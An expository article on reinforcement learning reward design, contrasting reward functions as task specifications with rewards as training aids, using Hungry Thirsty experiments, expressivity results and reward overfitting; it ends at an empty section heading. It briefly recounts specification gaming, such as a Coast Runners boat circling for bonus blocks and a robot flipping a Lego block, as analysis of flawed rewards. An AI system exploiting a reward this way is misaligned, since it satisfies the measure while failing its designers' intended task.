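# Reward functions as task specifications versus as training aids

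## What a reward function is and the two jobs it is given

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. A reward function is the rule that gives a number to each step the program takes. Designers use it to define the task, since the best behaviour is by definition the one that collects the most reward, and to provide the feedback from which a learning algorithm finds out what to do. One rule often serves both purposes, but an algorithm may learn very little from a rule that describes success exactly, or learn quickly from one that ranks the wrong behaviour highest.

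### The reinforcement learning loop

The agent is the program that makes the decisions, and the environment is everything it acts on. They interact in discrete steps, and at each step the environment is in some state, such as the position of a robot in a maze. The agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state, often with some randomness. The reward function maps the old state, the action and the new state to a number, the reward. A trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions, such as a drive from start to finish. Many tasks divide into separate attempts, called episodes, while others have no natural end.

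The score of a trajectory is its return, the sum of its rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 1, the return is a plain sum of the rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value, and with γ = 0.5, a reward only ten steps away keeps about 0.1%. The discount factor is formally part of the task, but *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) notes that people usually choose it to give an algorithm a workable horizon. In practice, then, it works like another algorithm setting.

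A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Its quality is its expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the environment and in the policy itself. An optimal policy has the highest expected return under a given reward function and discount factor. In a small enough world, one can calculate an optimal policy. For driving or chess nobody can, so one runs a learner instead. A learner is a learning algorithm together with its hyperparameters and its training budget. Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts earlier estimates. The policy the learner produces may or may not be close to optimal.

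### Sparse and dense rewards

A sparse reward is zero on almost every step. The standard example is a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A dense reward gives an informative number on most steps, for instance a small positive reward each time a robot gets closer to the exit of a maze.

The 1-for-success reward states the task without relying on the designer's guess about the right route. If an episode ends at the first success and γ = 1, the return is 1 for a successful trajectory and 0 for any other. A policy's expected return therefore equals its probability of success, and the policy with the highest expected return is the one that succeeds most often. However, the reward covers only what the designer includes. Escaping the maze in ten steps earns the same return as escaping in ten thousand, so a designer who cares about speed has to add a discount factor below 1 or a reward of −1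 for every step spent inside.

Such a reward can be hard to learn from. Suppose a task takes ten correct choices in a row, each from four possible actions. An agent that acts at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576). Every other attempt returns 0, whether it failed at the first choice or the last, so the learner can't tell from the reward how close it came.

Even after a first success the information spreads slowly. Q-learning, the algorithm that Singh, Lewis and Barto used in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. After a step that brings reward r and leads to state s′, it updates the estimate:

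Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxᵇ Q(s′, b) ]

The learning rate is α, and the last term is the best estimate among the actions b available in the new state. If all estimates start near zero and every reward is zero, the updates leave them near zero. The first success raises only the estimate for the final step before the goal. The next success can raise the estimate for the step before that, and the basic algorithm continues one step further back with each success. The length of real tasks adds another problem. Much of the value of a drive depends on whether the car reaches its destination, which is settled only at the end. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) observes that this delay of minutes or hours makes it hard to assign credit to any particular piece of driving.

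Designers respond by adding rewards for steps that usually lead to success, such as getting nearer to the goal or reaching a subgoal, and they mostly tune these additions by trial and error. An added reward of this kind is called a shaping term. It encourages a way of succeeding but does not measure success itself, so the agent can collect it without doing the task. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) recounts a well-known case from the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race as fast as possible and added a reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The best policy under the combined reward was to drive in circles and hit the same blocks over and over. Only shaping terms of certain mathematical forms are guaranteed not to change the best policy.

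### Two jobs and two tests

A specification reward is a reward function meant to define the task. It passes the test if the designer would accept its optimal policy's behaviour as the task done well. The result does not depend on the learning algorithm. The 1-for-success reward passes even if no existing algorithm could learn anything from it, and the Coast Runners reward fails even if some algorithm, stopped early enough, produced a boat that finished the race.

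A training reward is a reward function meant to help a learner. To test one, the designer trains a fixed learner on it and scores the resulting policy on the task metric, which is the designer's own measure of success and is separate from the training reward. They must be separate because a policy can score very well on the training reward and still fail at the task, as a boat does when it circles through green blocks. The result applies to that reward and learner together, because another algorithm, or the same algorithm with a different learning rate, may do badly with the same reward.

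Which test matters depends on the experimenter's goal. In Krakovna and colleagues' other main example, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues argue that this is a good sign if the researcher wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise a given reward. If the goal is to stack the blocks, it is a failure caused by the reward rather than the algorithm.

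They add that a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole in a slightly wrong reward, while a weaker one misses it and ends up closer to what the designer intended. A flawed specification can therefore look like a good training reward while the learner is weak, then stop working when someone swaps in a stronger learner. This makes good results with today's learner poor evidence that the specification is right.

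Research on reward design is divided in the same way. Knox and colleagues evaluate a proposed reward function independently of the algorithm that will optimise it. Singh and colleagues instead start with a given fitness function, which scores the agent's whole history, and define the best reward function for a particular agent as the one that leads that agent to the highest expected fitness across a range of environments. The reward function need not resemble the fitness function. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, likewise treat the agent's rewards as chosen to serve the designer's goals, and claim that well-designed internal rewards can improve performance. These positions are compatible as long as each side is clear about which job it means, but confusion starts when one function has to meet both standards.

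The split also appears in work on human minds. De Font Reaulx describes a "puzzle of reward": whatever serves as reward in people should be simple enough to match innate signals that update behaviour, but should also be what a person is ultimately trying to achieve. The proposed solution is again to separate the two roles.

### The advice in the textbooks

The standard textbooks firmly favor using reward functions as task specifications. In their artificial intelligence textbook, Russell and Norvig advise designers to base a performance measure on the results they want in the environment, not on how they think the agent should behave. In their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto write that the reward is for conveying "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Knox and colleagues cite both passages, endorse the rule and ask for a careful justification of any exception.

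A chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game, whereas one rewarded only for winning earns nothing for captures in a lost game. Sutton and Barto accept giving a learner prior knowledge, but they would put it in the initial policy or the initial value function, which is the agent's starting estimate of the return available from each state, rather than in the reward. A bad initial guess slows learning, but experience can correct it. A bad reward term remains part of the return, so more training makes the agent better at collecting it.

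Practice seldom follows this advice, and Booth and colleagues point out in a footnote that Sutton and Barto depart from it themselves. The case is Dyna-Q+, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises on simulated steps from that model as well as on real ones. Such an agent has a weakness. If a shortcut opens in a maze after the agent has settled on a longer route, its model contains no shortcut, and further practice on the model only confirms the old route. Sutton and Barto's remedy is to replace the reward r with

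r + κ√τ

where τ is the number of time steps since the agent last tried the action in question and κ is a small constant. With κ = 0.001, an action untried for 10,000 steps carries a bonus of 0.1. The bonus grows until a test of the neglected action looks worthwhile. It rewards exploration, which is a method, and has nothing to do with whether the agent reached the goal.

The example weakens the advice less than it first seems to. Sutton and Barto add the bonus only to the updates on simulated steps and keep the maze's reward for reaching the goal, so they change the training reward but not the specification. The example does undermine the idea that a single function, written purely to describe success, will always be enough to train on.

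### The Hungry Thirsty gridworld

Much of the experimental evidence on the two jobs comes from a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. Singh and colleagues devised it with a single unbroken lifetime for each agent, and Booth and colleagues adapted it to use short episodes. Both tests are practical in this world because the task metric is known and the world is small enough to compute the best behaviour under a given reward. They are rarely practical in applications like driving, where even stating the metric is hard.

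In Booth and colleagues' version the agent moves on a square grid of 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 cells, with walls that block some of the paths. Food sits in one randomly chosen corner and water in another, and both stay put for the whole of an agent's training. An episode lasts 200 steps. At each step the agent moves in one of the four compass directions, eats or drinks. The remaining rules concern its two needs:

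- The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step.
- Eating works only at the food, and only when the agent is not thirsty.
- Thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each step, and only drinking at the water removes it.

The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking does not directly add to this count. The best policy is to go to the water and drink whenever thirsty, and otherwise go to the food and eat until thirst returns, which takes ten steps on average.

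The difficulty depends heavily on where the food and water are. On the larger grid, they are 5 steps apart in the easiest layout and 16 in the hardest. If an agent has just drunk and walks straight to the food, the probability that it arrives without being thirsty is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, in the easiest layout and 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, in the hardest. An agent that does not yet know the rules learns that eating is possible only after it happens to drink, reach the food before getting thirsty again, and eat.

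All the reward functions in these experiments depend only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty. That gives four cases, so each reward function can be written as four numbers, [a, b, c, d]. The table shows three examples.

| | Hungry? | Thirsty? | [0, 0, 1, 1] | [−1, −1, 0, 0] | [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | yes | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| b | yes | no | 0 | −1 | −0.01 |
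| c | no | yes | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| d | no | no | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] expresses the task metric as a sparse reward. It gives 1 for each step without hunger, so its undiscounted sum over an episode equals the metric. Although a thirsty agent cannot eat, case c arises when thirst returns on the same step that the agent eats.

Singh and colleagues found that the reward [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5] worked best for their agent in the original version of the world. It is dense, and it contains a hint, because a hungry agent loses less per step once it has drunk. It is also twice as high when the agent is fed and thirsty as when it is fed and not thirsty, although the task metric treats those two cases alike.

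The reward [−1, −1, 0, 0] is [0, 0, 1, 1] with 1 subtracted from every entry. Since every episode lasts exactly 200 steps, the subtraction lowers the return of every trajectory by the same amount, with or without discounting, and the ranking of policies does not change. The two rewards are therefore equivalent as specifications, but they can affect learning quite differently. If Q-learning starts with estimates near zero, a penalty of −1 for each hungry step lowers the estimates for actions the agent has already tried, so untried actions look better and the agent explores them. Under [0, 0, 1, 1] a hungry agent receives 0 whatever it does, so the rewards do not encourage it to try new actions. Singh and colleagues suggest that the lack of negative rewards explains why the simplest rewards based on fitness alone, which have the same form as [0, 0, 1, 1], did very poorly with their agent.

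## Judging a reward by the behaviour of its optimal policy

To test a reward function as a specification, a designer fixes the environment and the discount factor, computes an optimal policy for the reward, and scores that policy on the task metric. The reward is valid if no other policy scores higher.

### The procedure in Hungry Thirsty

In a small world with known rules, a method called value iteration finds the optimal policy. It keeps an estimate V(s) of the best return available from each state s. The estimates can start at zero. The method then sweeps through all the states again and again, replacing each estimate with

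V(s) ← maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The sweeps stop once no estimate changes by more than a small threshold θ. In each state, the resulting policy takes the action that gives the maximum. The formula resembles the Q-learning update, but value iteration needs the probabilities in advance, whereas Q-learning learns from the effects of the actions it tries.

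Booth and colleagues run value iteration twice for each layout of Hungry Thirsty. The first run, with the sparse reward [0, 0, 1, 1] and γ = 0.99, produces the reference policy. The second uses the reward under test and the discount factor its designer chose. They then run each policy for 100 test episodes with a fixed random seed, and the reward is valid for that layout if both policies average the same number of steps without hunger. Booth and colleagues say that a reward encodes the task only if it is valid for all twelve placements of food and water. In their study, 53% of the 30 experts failed to meet this standard.

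The sweeps stop at a threshold of θ = 0.01, so the policies are only approximately optimal. At γ = 0.99, the value estimates can still be off by about 1 at that point. This error is small compared with 100, the value of a constant reward of 1 per step, but it could matter for a reward whose entries are all tiny.

### One reward at two distances

One participant in Booth and colleagues' study submitted the reward [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. They found it valid when food and water were in adjacent corners but not when they were in opposite corners, where its optimal policy leaves the agent hungry and not thirsty. The reward looks sensible because it is highest when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty. It would also pass the screen used in their computational experiments, which rejects any reward that gives at least as much for being hungry and not thirsty as for either state in which the agent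 is not hungry.

A rough calculation, not taken from the study, illustrates why the distance between food and water matters. It compares the long-run average reward per step of two policies, ignoring the discount factor and the 200-step limit, and assumes that thirst can return on any step, including one on which the agent drinks or eats. On the 4 × 4 grid, food and water are 3 steps apart in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest.

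The first policy stays at the water and drinks forever. After each step, the agent is hungry but not thirsty with probability 0.9, and both hungry and thirsty with probability 0.1. The policy's average reward is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−0.05) = 0.445, wherever the food is.

The second policy alternates between water and food. An agent that reaches the food eats for ten steps on average, earning a reward of 1.0 on each step except the last, when thirst returns and it earns 0.5. It then walks back at −0.05 per step. If every outward journey succeeded, a round trip at distance 9 would take 29 steps (1 drinking, 9 walking out, 10 eating and 9 walking back) and average about 0.48 per step, so alternating would still beat drinking forever.

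However, many outward journeys fail because an agent that becomes thirsty on the way has to turn round and drink again. The chance of reaching the food without becoming thirsty is 0.9³, or 73%, for a 3-step journey and 0.9⁹, or 39%, for a 9-step journey. The table includes the interrupted journeys. A cycle starts when a thirsty agent drinks and ends when the agent is next thirsty at the water.

| | 3 steps apart | 9 steps apart |
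|---|---|---|
| Alternating: average steps per cycle | 12.4 | 15.5 |
| Alternating: average reward per cycle | 7.64 | 5.94 |
| Alternating: average reward per step | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Drinking forever: average reward per step | 0.445 | 0.445 |
| Alternating: share of steps without hunger | 53% | 22% |
| Drinking forever: share of steps without hunger | 0% | 0% |

At 3 steps the reward favours alternating, as the task metric does. At 9 steps it favours an agent that never eats, with the switch between 6 and 7 steps. This happens because the agent receives 0.5 for being hungry and not thirsty, which it can collect on every step it spends at the water. The participant remarked during the session that an agent would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water than search for food, but still submitted a reward with that flaw.

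### Why the discount factor belongs to the test and the learner does not

The test depends on the environment, the reward and the discount factor. Any method that finds the optimal policy exactly could replace value iteration, and settings such as the learning rate don't affect the result. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* describes the choice of reward and discount factor as ranking all policies by expected return, for a given distribution of starting states, and this ranking exists before any agent is trained.

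A reward can have several optimal policies, so a sound test requires all of them to do well at the task, not just the one the solver returns. If every step earns 0, for example, every policy is optimal, including the best one for the task, yet the reward contains no information about the task.

Changing the discount factor γ can change the optimal policy even when the rewards stay the same. In Knox's example, an agent chooses repeatedly between two loops that each take two steps. The first loop gives rewards of 1 and then 0, and the second gives 0 and then 2. The discounted return from one lap is 1 for the first loop and 2γ for the second, so the optimal policy switches from the first loop to the second when γ rises above 0.5.

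Knox distinguishes the problem's discount factor from the one an algorithm uses internally, which is often lower to make learning more stable. The specification test concerns the problem's discount factor. For tasks that divide into episodes, Knox recommends no discounting in the problem, partly because people do not judge outcomes by exponential discounting. Autonomous driving often uses ten time steps per second, so at γ = 0.99 a reward 46 seconds away keeps only 1% of its value. A specification with that discount factor would give almost no weight to arriving at the destination on most drives.

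### Looser and stricter versions of "the same task"

The validity test compares only the best policies. Two rewards can specify the same task in this sense and differ in many other ways.

The loosest version requires only that two rewards have the *same optimal policies*. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an observer who sees only optimal behaviour cannot tell such rewards apart. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how much these rewards can differ. One can assign any value to each state, then adjust the rewards in any way that fits those values and keeps the same actions best.

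*Same ranking of all policies.* Here the rewards must also put the mediocre and bad policies in the same order. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives the exact condition. For a fixed environment and discount factor, two rewards rank all policies alike if and only if a combination of these changes turns one into the other:

- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
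- adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ is any function that gives a number to each state (potential shaping)
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward

When the environment is random, two rewards that rank policies the same way may rank trajectories differently, and vice versa. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. A reward of 1 for X and 0 for Y gives the action the same expected reward as 0 for X and 1 for Y, so the ranking of policies does not change, but the ranking of the two trajectories reverses.

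The opposite case, in which a reward ranks trajectories correctly but has the wrong optimal policy, is more worrying for a designer. Knox gives a successful drive a return of 10, a car that stays parked 0, and a crash −50, which is the right order. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time then has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it beats staying parked, which Knox presents as a mismatch with human preferences. If a crash were −200 instead, the order would be the same, but the policy's expected return would be −11, and an agent choosing between these two policies would stay parked.

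A change to the reward function preserves both rankings if it only multiplies the return of every possible trajectory by the same positive factor and adds the same constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that potential shaping adds the same constant to every return when the potential function Φ has the same value in all starting states.

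If an added term preserves the optimal policies of every reward, it also preserves every reward's full ranking of policies. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves this by considering a reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. If adding a term F leaves the optimal policies unchanged, every policy must also be optimal under F alone, so F gives all policies the same expected return. Adding F to any other reward then shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, which keeps their ranking the same. A term that preserves the optimal policies but reorders the others can therefore do so only for particular rewards.

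### What a reward can express

Some tasks have no valid reward. The reward hypothesis, proposed by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examine this claim for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step, in environments with finitely many states and actions. They explicitly set aside the effect of reward on learning, so their results concern reward only as a specification.

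Abel and colleagues let a designer state the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each form, they prove that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one example, the environment has two states and two actions, and the agent should use a different action in each state. Two policies do this, but no Markov reward can make only those two optimal. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so a policy that uses the same action in both states is also optimal.

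A reward can express some sets of acceptable policies only if the policies in the set may differ in value. Suppose that in a similar environment the only unacceptable policy is to take the second action in both states. Any reward that makes the other three policies optimal makes this one optimal too. But if the reward is slightly lower for the second action in each state, the unacceptable policy has the lowest value of the four.

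Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weights are the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take each action in each state. Requiring one policy to beat another therefore gives a linear inequality, and a standard method called linear programming can solve all the inequalities together. When Abel and colleagues tested the algorithm on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, they found sets with no suitable reward in nearly every setting. Such sets were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

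They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one reward that suits them all. Booth and colleagues' requirement that a reward work in every layout would therefore be impossible to meet for some tasks. The requirement is fair in Hungry Thirsty, because [0, 0, 1, 1] adds up to the task metric wherever the food and water are.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, approach the question from the designer's preferences. They start with preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. They prove that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

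- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

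The first four are the classic conditions for expected utility, and they guarantee a number u for each whole history. A designer could always reward each step with the resulting increase in u, but that reward might depend on everything that came before. The fifth condition removes this dependence. It gives

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where h is the rest of the history and r(t) depends only on the step t. The discount factor can vary from step to step, and the preferences themselves determine it. This is another reason to count it as part of the specification.

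The two-state example breaks the fifth condition because the agent's first action reverses which second action is better. Bowling and colleagues cite later work that solves this problem by enlarging the state. If the state records the earlier action, a reward can penalise repeating it. In Abel and colleagues' other type of counterexample, the policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reject a preference between such policies as a goal, since the policies produce the same histories. Their reply is convincing if the designer cares only about outcomes.

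Limits on averages cause a more lasting problem. Suppose a designer wants the fastest delivery robot whose expected number of collisions stays below a limit. A fast policy that breaks the limit is worse than a slow one that respects it. If the designer mixes each with a third, very safe policy, both mixtures may respect the limit, and the one containing the fast policy is then better. This reversal violates independence. Such tasks are easy to describe and common in engineering, but in general no single reward captures them.

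A Markov reward can also fail to express aversion to risk. In Bowling and colleagues' example, chance first gives the agent 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. Suppose the designer ranks policies by the average total minus a multiple of the total's variance. If that multiple is greater than 2, the best policy picks the opposite of what chance gave, so that the total is always 1. A policy that cannot remember the first result cannot do this. Here too, adding that result to the state fixes the problem.

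Other ways of stating objectives cover more tasks. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several reward signals together can characterise any set of deterministic policies, although Bowling and colleagues reply that this extra range requires giving up at least one of their conditions. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares many alternatives, including formal logic, and finds none that is both the most expressive and easy to optimise.

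### Objections to the test

The most practical objection is that nobody can compute an optimal policy for a real robot or car. Value iteration has to visit every state, and a camera image alone has far too many possible values. Designers usually train a policy on the reward instead and watch what it does. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, note that this takes a lot of computation and can lead designers to fit the reward to one algorithm. It also makes failures hard to interpret, because either the reward or the learner could be the cause.

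A designer can often learn something about the optimal policy without computing it. Knox recommends rewards whose return is easy to interpret. If the reward is −1 per step until the goal, with no discounting, the expected return is the negative of the average number of steps to the goal, so the optimal policy is the one that reaches the goal fastest on average. For rewards that combine many terms, comparing the returns of a few hand-written trajectories can expose errors, though it cannot prove the reward valid.

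A second complaint is that real learners never reach the optimal policy, so its behaviour is irrelevant. In a maze that Knox describes, based on an argument by Naik and colleagues, the agent's function approximator may even be unable to express the optimal policy. Of the policies it can express, one is better from some starting cells and another from others, so none is best everywhere. This limits what the test can predict about a particular agent, but the test is still useful because a learner that improves its return is moving up the reward's ranking of policies, towards the optimal one.

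Two rewards with the same optimal policy can treat imperfect policies differently, so judging a reward requires a stricter test than checking its optimal policy. Abel and colleagues use a grid with a goal and a fire to show that specifying only the best behaviour leaves out the difference between walking into the fire and standing still. Suppose movement is reliable, γ is below 1, and both the goal and the fire end the episode. A reward of +1 for the goal and 0 for the fire has the same optimal policy as one with +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. But under the first reward, an agent that walks into the fire scores no worse than one that never moves.

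Muslimani and colleagues argue that judging rewards only by their optimal policies is especially limiting when an agent learns during use, because its performance over its whole lifetime then matters. Comparing how the reward and the designer rank all policies would catch the problem in the grid, but the designer would have to decide how bad each kind of failure is, and very few rewards would match the designer's ranking exactly. The optimal-policy test is easier to pass and still catches serious errors, such as the reward that leads the agent never to leave the water.

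## Judging a reward by what one learner produces

The quality of a training reward depends on what a particular learner does with it, so changing the learner can change which reward is best, even if the task stays the same.

### The optimal reward for a given agent

Singh, Lewis and Barto drew this idea from evolution. Natural selection judges animals by their reproductive success, but an animal learns from hunger, pleasure and curiosity. In the same way, a designer can judge an agent by one measure and train it with another. A follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gives the formula for the optimal reward r\*:

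r\* = argmaxᵣ E[ F(h) ], where e ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), e⟩

To evaluate a reward r, one draws an environment e from a distribution P and lets the agent A learn from r in e for its whole lifetime. The fitness function F then scores the resulting history h. The optimal reward has the highest average score over the environments and any other randomness.

The candidates must include the fitness-based reward, whose sum over a lifetime equals the fitness. The optimal reward therefore can't do worse on average than the fitness-based one. This is true by definition, so experiments are needed only to measure how often another reward does better, and by how much.

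This test differs from the one for specifications in two ways. First, the fitness of a history is the total food eaten in it, with no discounting. The discount factor is part of the agent, so it affects fitness only by changing what the agent learns and therefore how much it eats. Second, fitness covers the whole lifetime, including mistakes made while learning, which suits an animal or a robot that learns on the job. A designer who trains in simulation and deploys only the finished policy would score that policy alone, and might prefer a reward that leads to slower learning but better final behaviour.

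### The search in Hungry Thirsty

Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions in the original Hungry Thirsty world, where each agent lives for 75,000 steps without a reset. The agents used Q-learning with γ = 0.99. Each reward's score was its best average over a coarse grid of learning rates and exploration rates, so no reward scored poorly merely because its settings were unsuitable.

Many rewards outperformed the best fitness-based reward throughout the agents' lives. The best was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5]. Its hint is an extra penalty of 0.04 per step when a hungry agent is also thirsty. All the rewards that outperformed the best fitness-based one penalized thirst in this way, and performance peaked when the penalty was 0.04.

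The penalty helps because it gives the agent something to learn before it has ever eaten. Drinking cuts the loss on the next step from 0.05 to 0.01, so the agent can learn that water is useful and how to reach it. It then spends more time in the only condition in which eating works. Q-learning would eventually find the best policy under a fitness-based reward too, but the agent has only 75,000 steps in its lifetime.

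A larger hint can make agents do worse. Some of the rewards kept agents free of thirst far more often than the winning reward did, but those agents ate too little. The hint in the winning reward makes water attractive but not worth staying at, because an agent that drinks forever earns about 0.9 × (−0.01) + 0.1 × (−0.05) = −0.014 per step, while eating earns at least 0.5.

In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues placed two boxes in the grid. A closed box normally contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. In one condition, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so agents could not gain fitness during that time. The best of 54,000 rewards still made opening boxes worthwhile, because it penalised a hungry agent by 0.01 when a box was half-open and by 0.05 otherwise. Agents trained with it had already learned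 to find and open the boxes when the food appeared, while agents trained with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning this at step 10,000.

The reward could encourage opening boxes because every environment in the experiment had boxes worth opening. The positions of the boxes varied, so each agent had to learn them for itself. A hint in the reward is useful when it holds across all the environments the agent might face.

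### Why a limited agent can do better with a different reward

Sorg and colleagues explain these gains by the agent's limitations. They separate the designer's reward, which measures success, from an internal reward that the agent tries to maximise. Most researchers use the same reward for both. Sorg and colleagues argue that the two should often differ, and that how they should differ depends on what the agent can't do.

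Their simplest example is an agent that plans only a few steps ahead. It lives in a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors and earns a reward of 1 for each worm it eats. After each meal, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other corridors, up to eight planning steps away. If the agent looks three steps ahead and the worm is six steps away, every plan it considers earns 0, so it picks an action at random.

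The internal reward adds a bonus of 1 − 1/c for taking an action, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in the same state. Repeating an action earns a bonus of 0.5 after two steps and 0.95 after twenty. The bonus gives the agent a way to choose between plans that all miss the worm, so it searches the corridors systematically. Sorg and colleagues tuned the weights on the bonus and on eating separately for each planning depth. At some depths, the tuned reward did as well as looking two steps further ahead with the designer's reward. It gave no benefit at depth 0, where the agent can't plan, or at depths of 8 or more, where the designer's reward already produced optimal behaviour.

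Three further experiments used agents that could plan as far ahead as needed but had a faulty model of the world. In the first, the agent could see the worm only when standing on it. In the second, the agent could not tell two locations in a dark room apart. In the third, a fan blew the agent away from the worm in a way the agent's model could not represent. The table gives the number of worms eaten per step.

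| Limitation | Random actions | Designer's reward | Best internal reward | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm hidden from view | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Fan | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

For the hidden worm, the reference agent can remember which places it has searched. In the other two worlds, it is the best of the agents that avoid the troublesome spot. With the worm hidden, the designer's reward did far worse than random actions, probably because a planner that treats partial information as complete can repeat the same useless actions indefinitely. The best internal reward gave the novelty bonus a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147, which would be a poor description of the goal.

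In the dark room and fan worlds, the internal reward penalised entering areas where the agent's model made large errors, so the agent took the long way round. The rewards also transferred well between the two worlds. The reward tuned for the fan scored 0.0896 in the dark room, slightly more than the reward tuned there, and the dark-room reward scored 0.0782 with the fan. But the agent was the same in both worlds, so this is little evidence of how the rewards would work with a different learner.

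A final experiment used Acrobot, a standard task in which a two-part arm must swing its tip above a line. The designer's reward is −1 per step until the tip gets there. A Q-learning agent needed fewer steps over its first 50 episodes with a reward of roughly −0.1 plus the height of the tip than with the designer's reward. This held at every resolution of the agent's value function except the coarsest.

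Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a different reward, because it could maximise the designer's reward directly. The benefit of an internal reward should therefore shrink as agents improve. They optimised the internal reward but mostly left the agent's other settings at conventional values, so their comparisons probably overstate this benefit. Better settings might have produced some of the gain.

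### Rewards that are correct and fast to learn from

One way to combine the two tests is to require a correct optimal policy and then look for the reward that lets an agent learn it fastest. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman do this in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022), which Booth and colleagues summarise. Sowerby and colleagues use linear programming to construct rewards that have the desired optimal policy, then count how many training steps a Q-learning agent needs to converge on it.

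A faulty specification can't win this comparison, however quickly an agent learns from it, but learning speed still depends on the learner. Sowerby and colleagues call their work preliminary and tested mostly one Q-learning algorithm with fixed hyperparameters. Booth and colleagues suggest that fast learning may come from the combination of a reward and those settings rather than from the reward alone.

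### Reward overfitting

Booth and colleagues turn this concern into a definition. A learning context consists of an algorithm, its hyperparameters and an environment. Let J(r, D) be the average task metric of the policies that result from training with reward r in the contexts D. A reward r₁ is overfit to a smaller set of contexts D₁, drawn from D, if some other reward r₂ satisfies both inequalities:

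J(r₁, D₁) > J(r₂, D₁)

J(r₁, D) < J(r₂, D)

Suppose D contains two equally important algorithms. Reward r₁ scores 100 with the first and 20 with the second, while r₂ scores 80 and 70. A designer who tries only the first algorithm will choose r₁. But r₁ averages 60 across both algorithms and r₂ averages 75, so r₁ is overfit to the first.

Booth and colleagues adapted the idea of an overfit reward from supervised learning, where a model overfits when it does well on its training data and badly on new data. The comparison is imperfect because a designer who will only ever use one algorithm loses nothing by choosing r₁. By definition, a reward is overfit if it is the best one for a particular learner but another reward is best across the wider set of learners. Singh and colleagues' optimal reward can therefore be overfit, which is a fault only if someone will use it with another learner.

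Researchers routinely judge a reward by what one learner produces when they compare algorithms. Suppose someone tunes a reward for an algorithm, then removes one component of the algorithm to see whether it was useful. If performance drops, the component may have been valuable, or the reward may have suited the complete algorithm better. The comparison is even less fair when the same reward is also used to measure success.

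### The experiments with 5,196 and 107 rewards

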